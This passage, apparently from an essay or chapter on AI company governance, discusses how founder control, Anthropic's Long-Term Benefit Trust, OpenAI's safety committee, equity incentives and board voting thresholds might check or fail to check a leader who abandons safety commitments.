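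Anthropic's change of policy poses a bigger problem for the theory. No staff revolt, supplier's ultimatum or takeover bid is known to have come before it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that nobody forced the company and that the race had made the promise a disadvantage. Competitors can put pressure on Anthropic without owning its stock, by releasing better models. Superstakeholders might still have mattered indirectly, if Anthropic's leaders feared that falling behind would drive away staff and investors, but there is no public evidence that this fear was decisive.

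The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* showed that employees with equity do not always want to go faster either, so the theory predicts their financial interest better than their behaviour.

The chapter suggests changing that interest by giving staff more shares if their company meets its safety goals. The board could manipulate the goals, so an outside body such as Anthropic's trust might have to judge them. Shares that vest after three years would also give staff little reason to guard against a danger that takes ten years to appear.

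Another of its suggestions is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose such a loan would become 5% of the company. Ignoring the money saved by not repaying it, breaking the commitment would have to raise the company's value by

1 / 0.95 − 1 = 5.3%

before the existing shareholders gained anything. This would make a broken promise costly no matter who was chief executive. But a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars might find few lenders willing to accept low interest for the sake of its mission.

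### Protecting a decision instead of a person

Extra votes determine who can dismiss a leader, while other devices limit what the company can do, whoever leads it. The table compares founder control with four of these other devices, though the last also gives its holders power over whether the leader keeps the job.

| Device | Who could stop a leader who abandons caution? | Who could wrongly remove a leader who keeps to it? |
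|---|---|---|
| A founder's majority of the votes, as at Meta and SpaceX | Nobody inside the company | Nobody |
| A committee that can halt a release, as at OpenAI | The committee | The directors, though the halt would remain |
| Directors who must ignore profit on safety, as at OpenAI | The directors | The same directors, by giving another reason |
| Enforcement by attorneys general, as at OpenAI | A court, probably after a long delay | The directors, if the court acts too late |
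| Trustees who choose most of the board, as at Anthropic | The trust's directors | The same directors |

A halting committee separates the two powers most clearly, because its block would still hold after a change of chief executive. Anthropic's trust has a narrower power of this kind. Williams and Freund write that the trust and the board must both approve Anthropic's risk report if the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those its competitors create. It is less clear whether a refusal would stop the model.

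The trust will matter more after the founders leave. If the trustees then lost interest in safety, someone else would need to act. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter, relying on a description by Anthropic's lawyers, notes that only the company and some large, long-term shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. They might sue trustees who cost them money, but would have little reason to sue trustees who let the company take a profitable risk. The attorneys general who enforce OpenAI's settlement have no such financial interest.

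People appointed to protect a mission can also make mistakes in good faith. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue in an abstract reproduced by LexBlog that the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Anthropic's trustees might likewise defeat their own purpose by dismissing a cautious leader to keep the company in the lead. Their reasons could be much the same as those Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise.

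### Why one check weakens another

Making a cautious leader harder to dismiss also protects a reckless one. Suppose a board of seven must judge which kind it has. Each director independently has a 70% chance of voting to dismiss a reckless leader and a 30% chance of voting to dismiss a cautious one. The rule for dismissal then determines whether the board more often keeps a reckless leader or dismisses a cautious one.

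| Votes needed to dismiss | Reckless leader keeps the job | Cautious leader loses the job |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 of 7 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 7 | 35.3% | 2.9% |
| 6 of 7 | 67.1% | 0.4% |

Requiring a fifth vote makes a wrongful dismissal much rarer but nearly triples the chance that a reckless leader keeps the job. Real directors influence one another, so the exact figures would differ. Unlike a change to the voting rule, better evidence would reduce both mistakes.

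Giving a committee power over releases avoids some of this conflict, because the directors could then protect the leader's job without giving the leader full control over releases. But the committee needs protection too, since the chief executive's allies could undo its decision to block a release if they were able to replace its members. A committee that nobody can replace, however, is as entrenched as any founder, even if it stops caring about safety or blocks a model that would help defend against attacks.

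A strict rule can also bias the evidence. If training stops automatically when a model crosses a danger threshold, everyone who would lose money from the halt has a reason to find that the model falls just short. Karnofsky saw this as a reason to loosen the rule. Another option is to keep the rule and have someone who wouldn't lose money test the model.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's policy gives them no power to stop a model.
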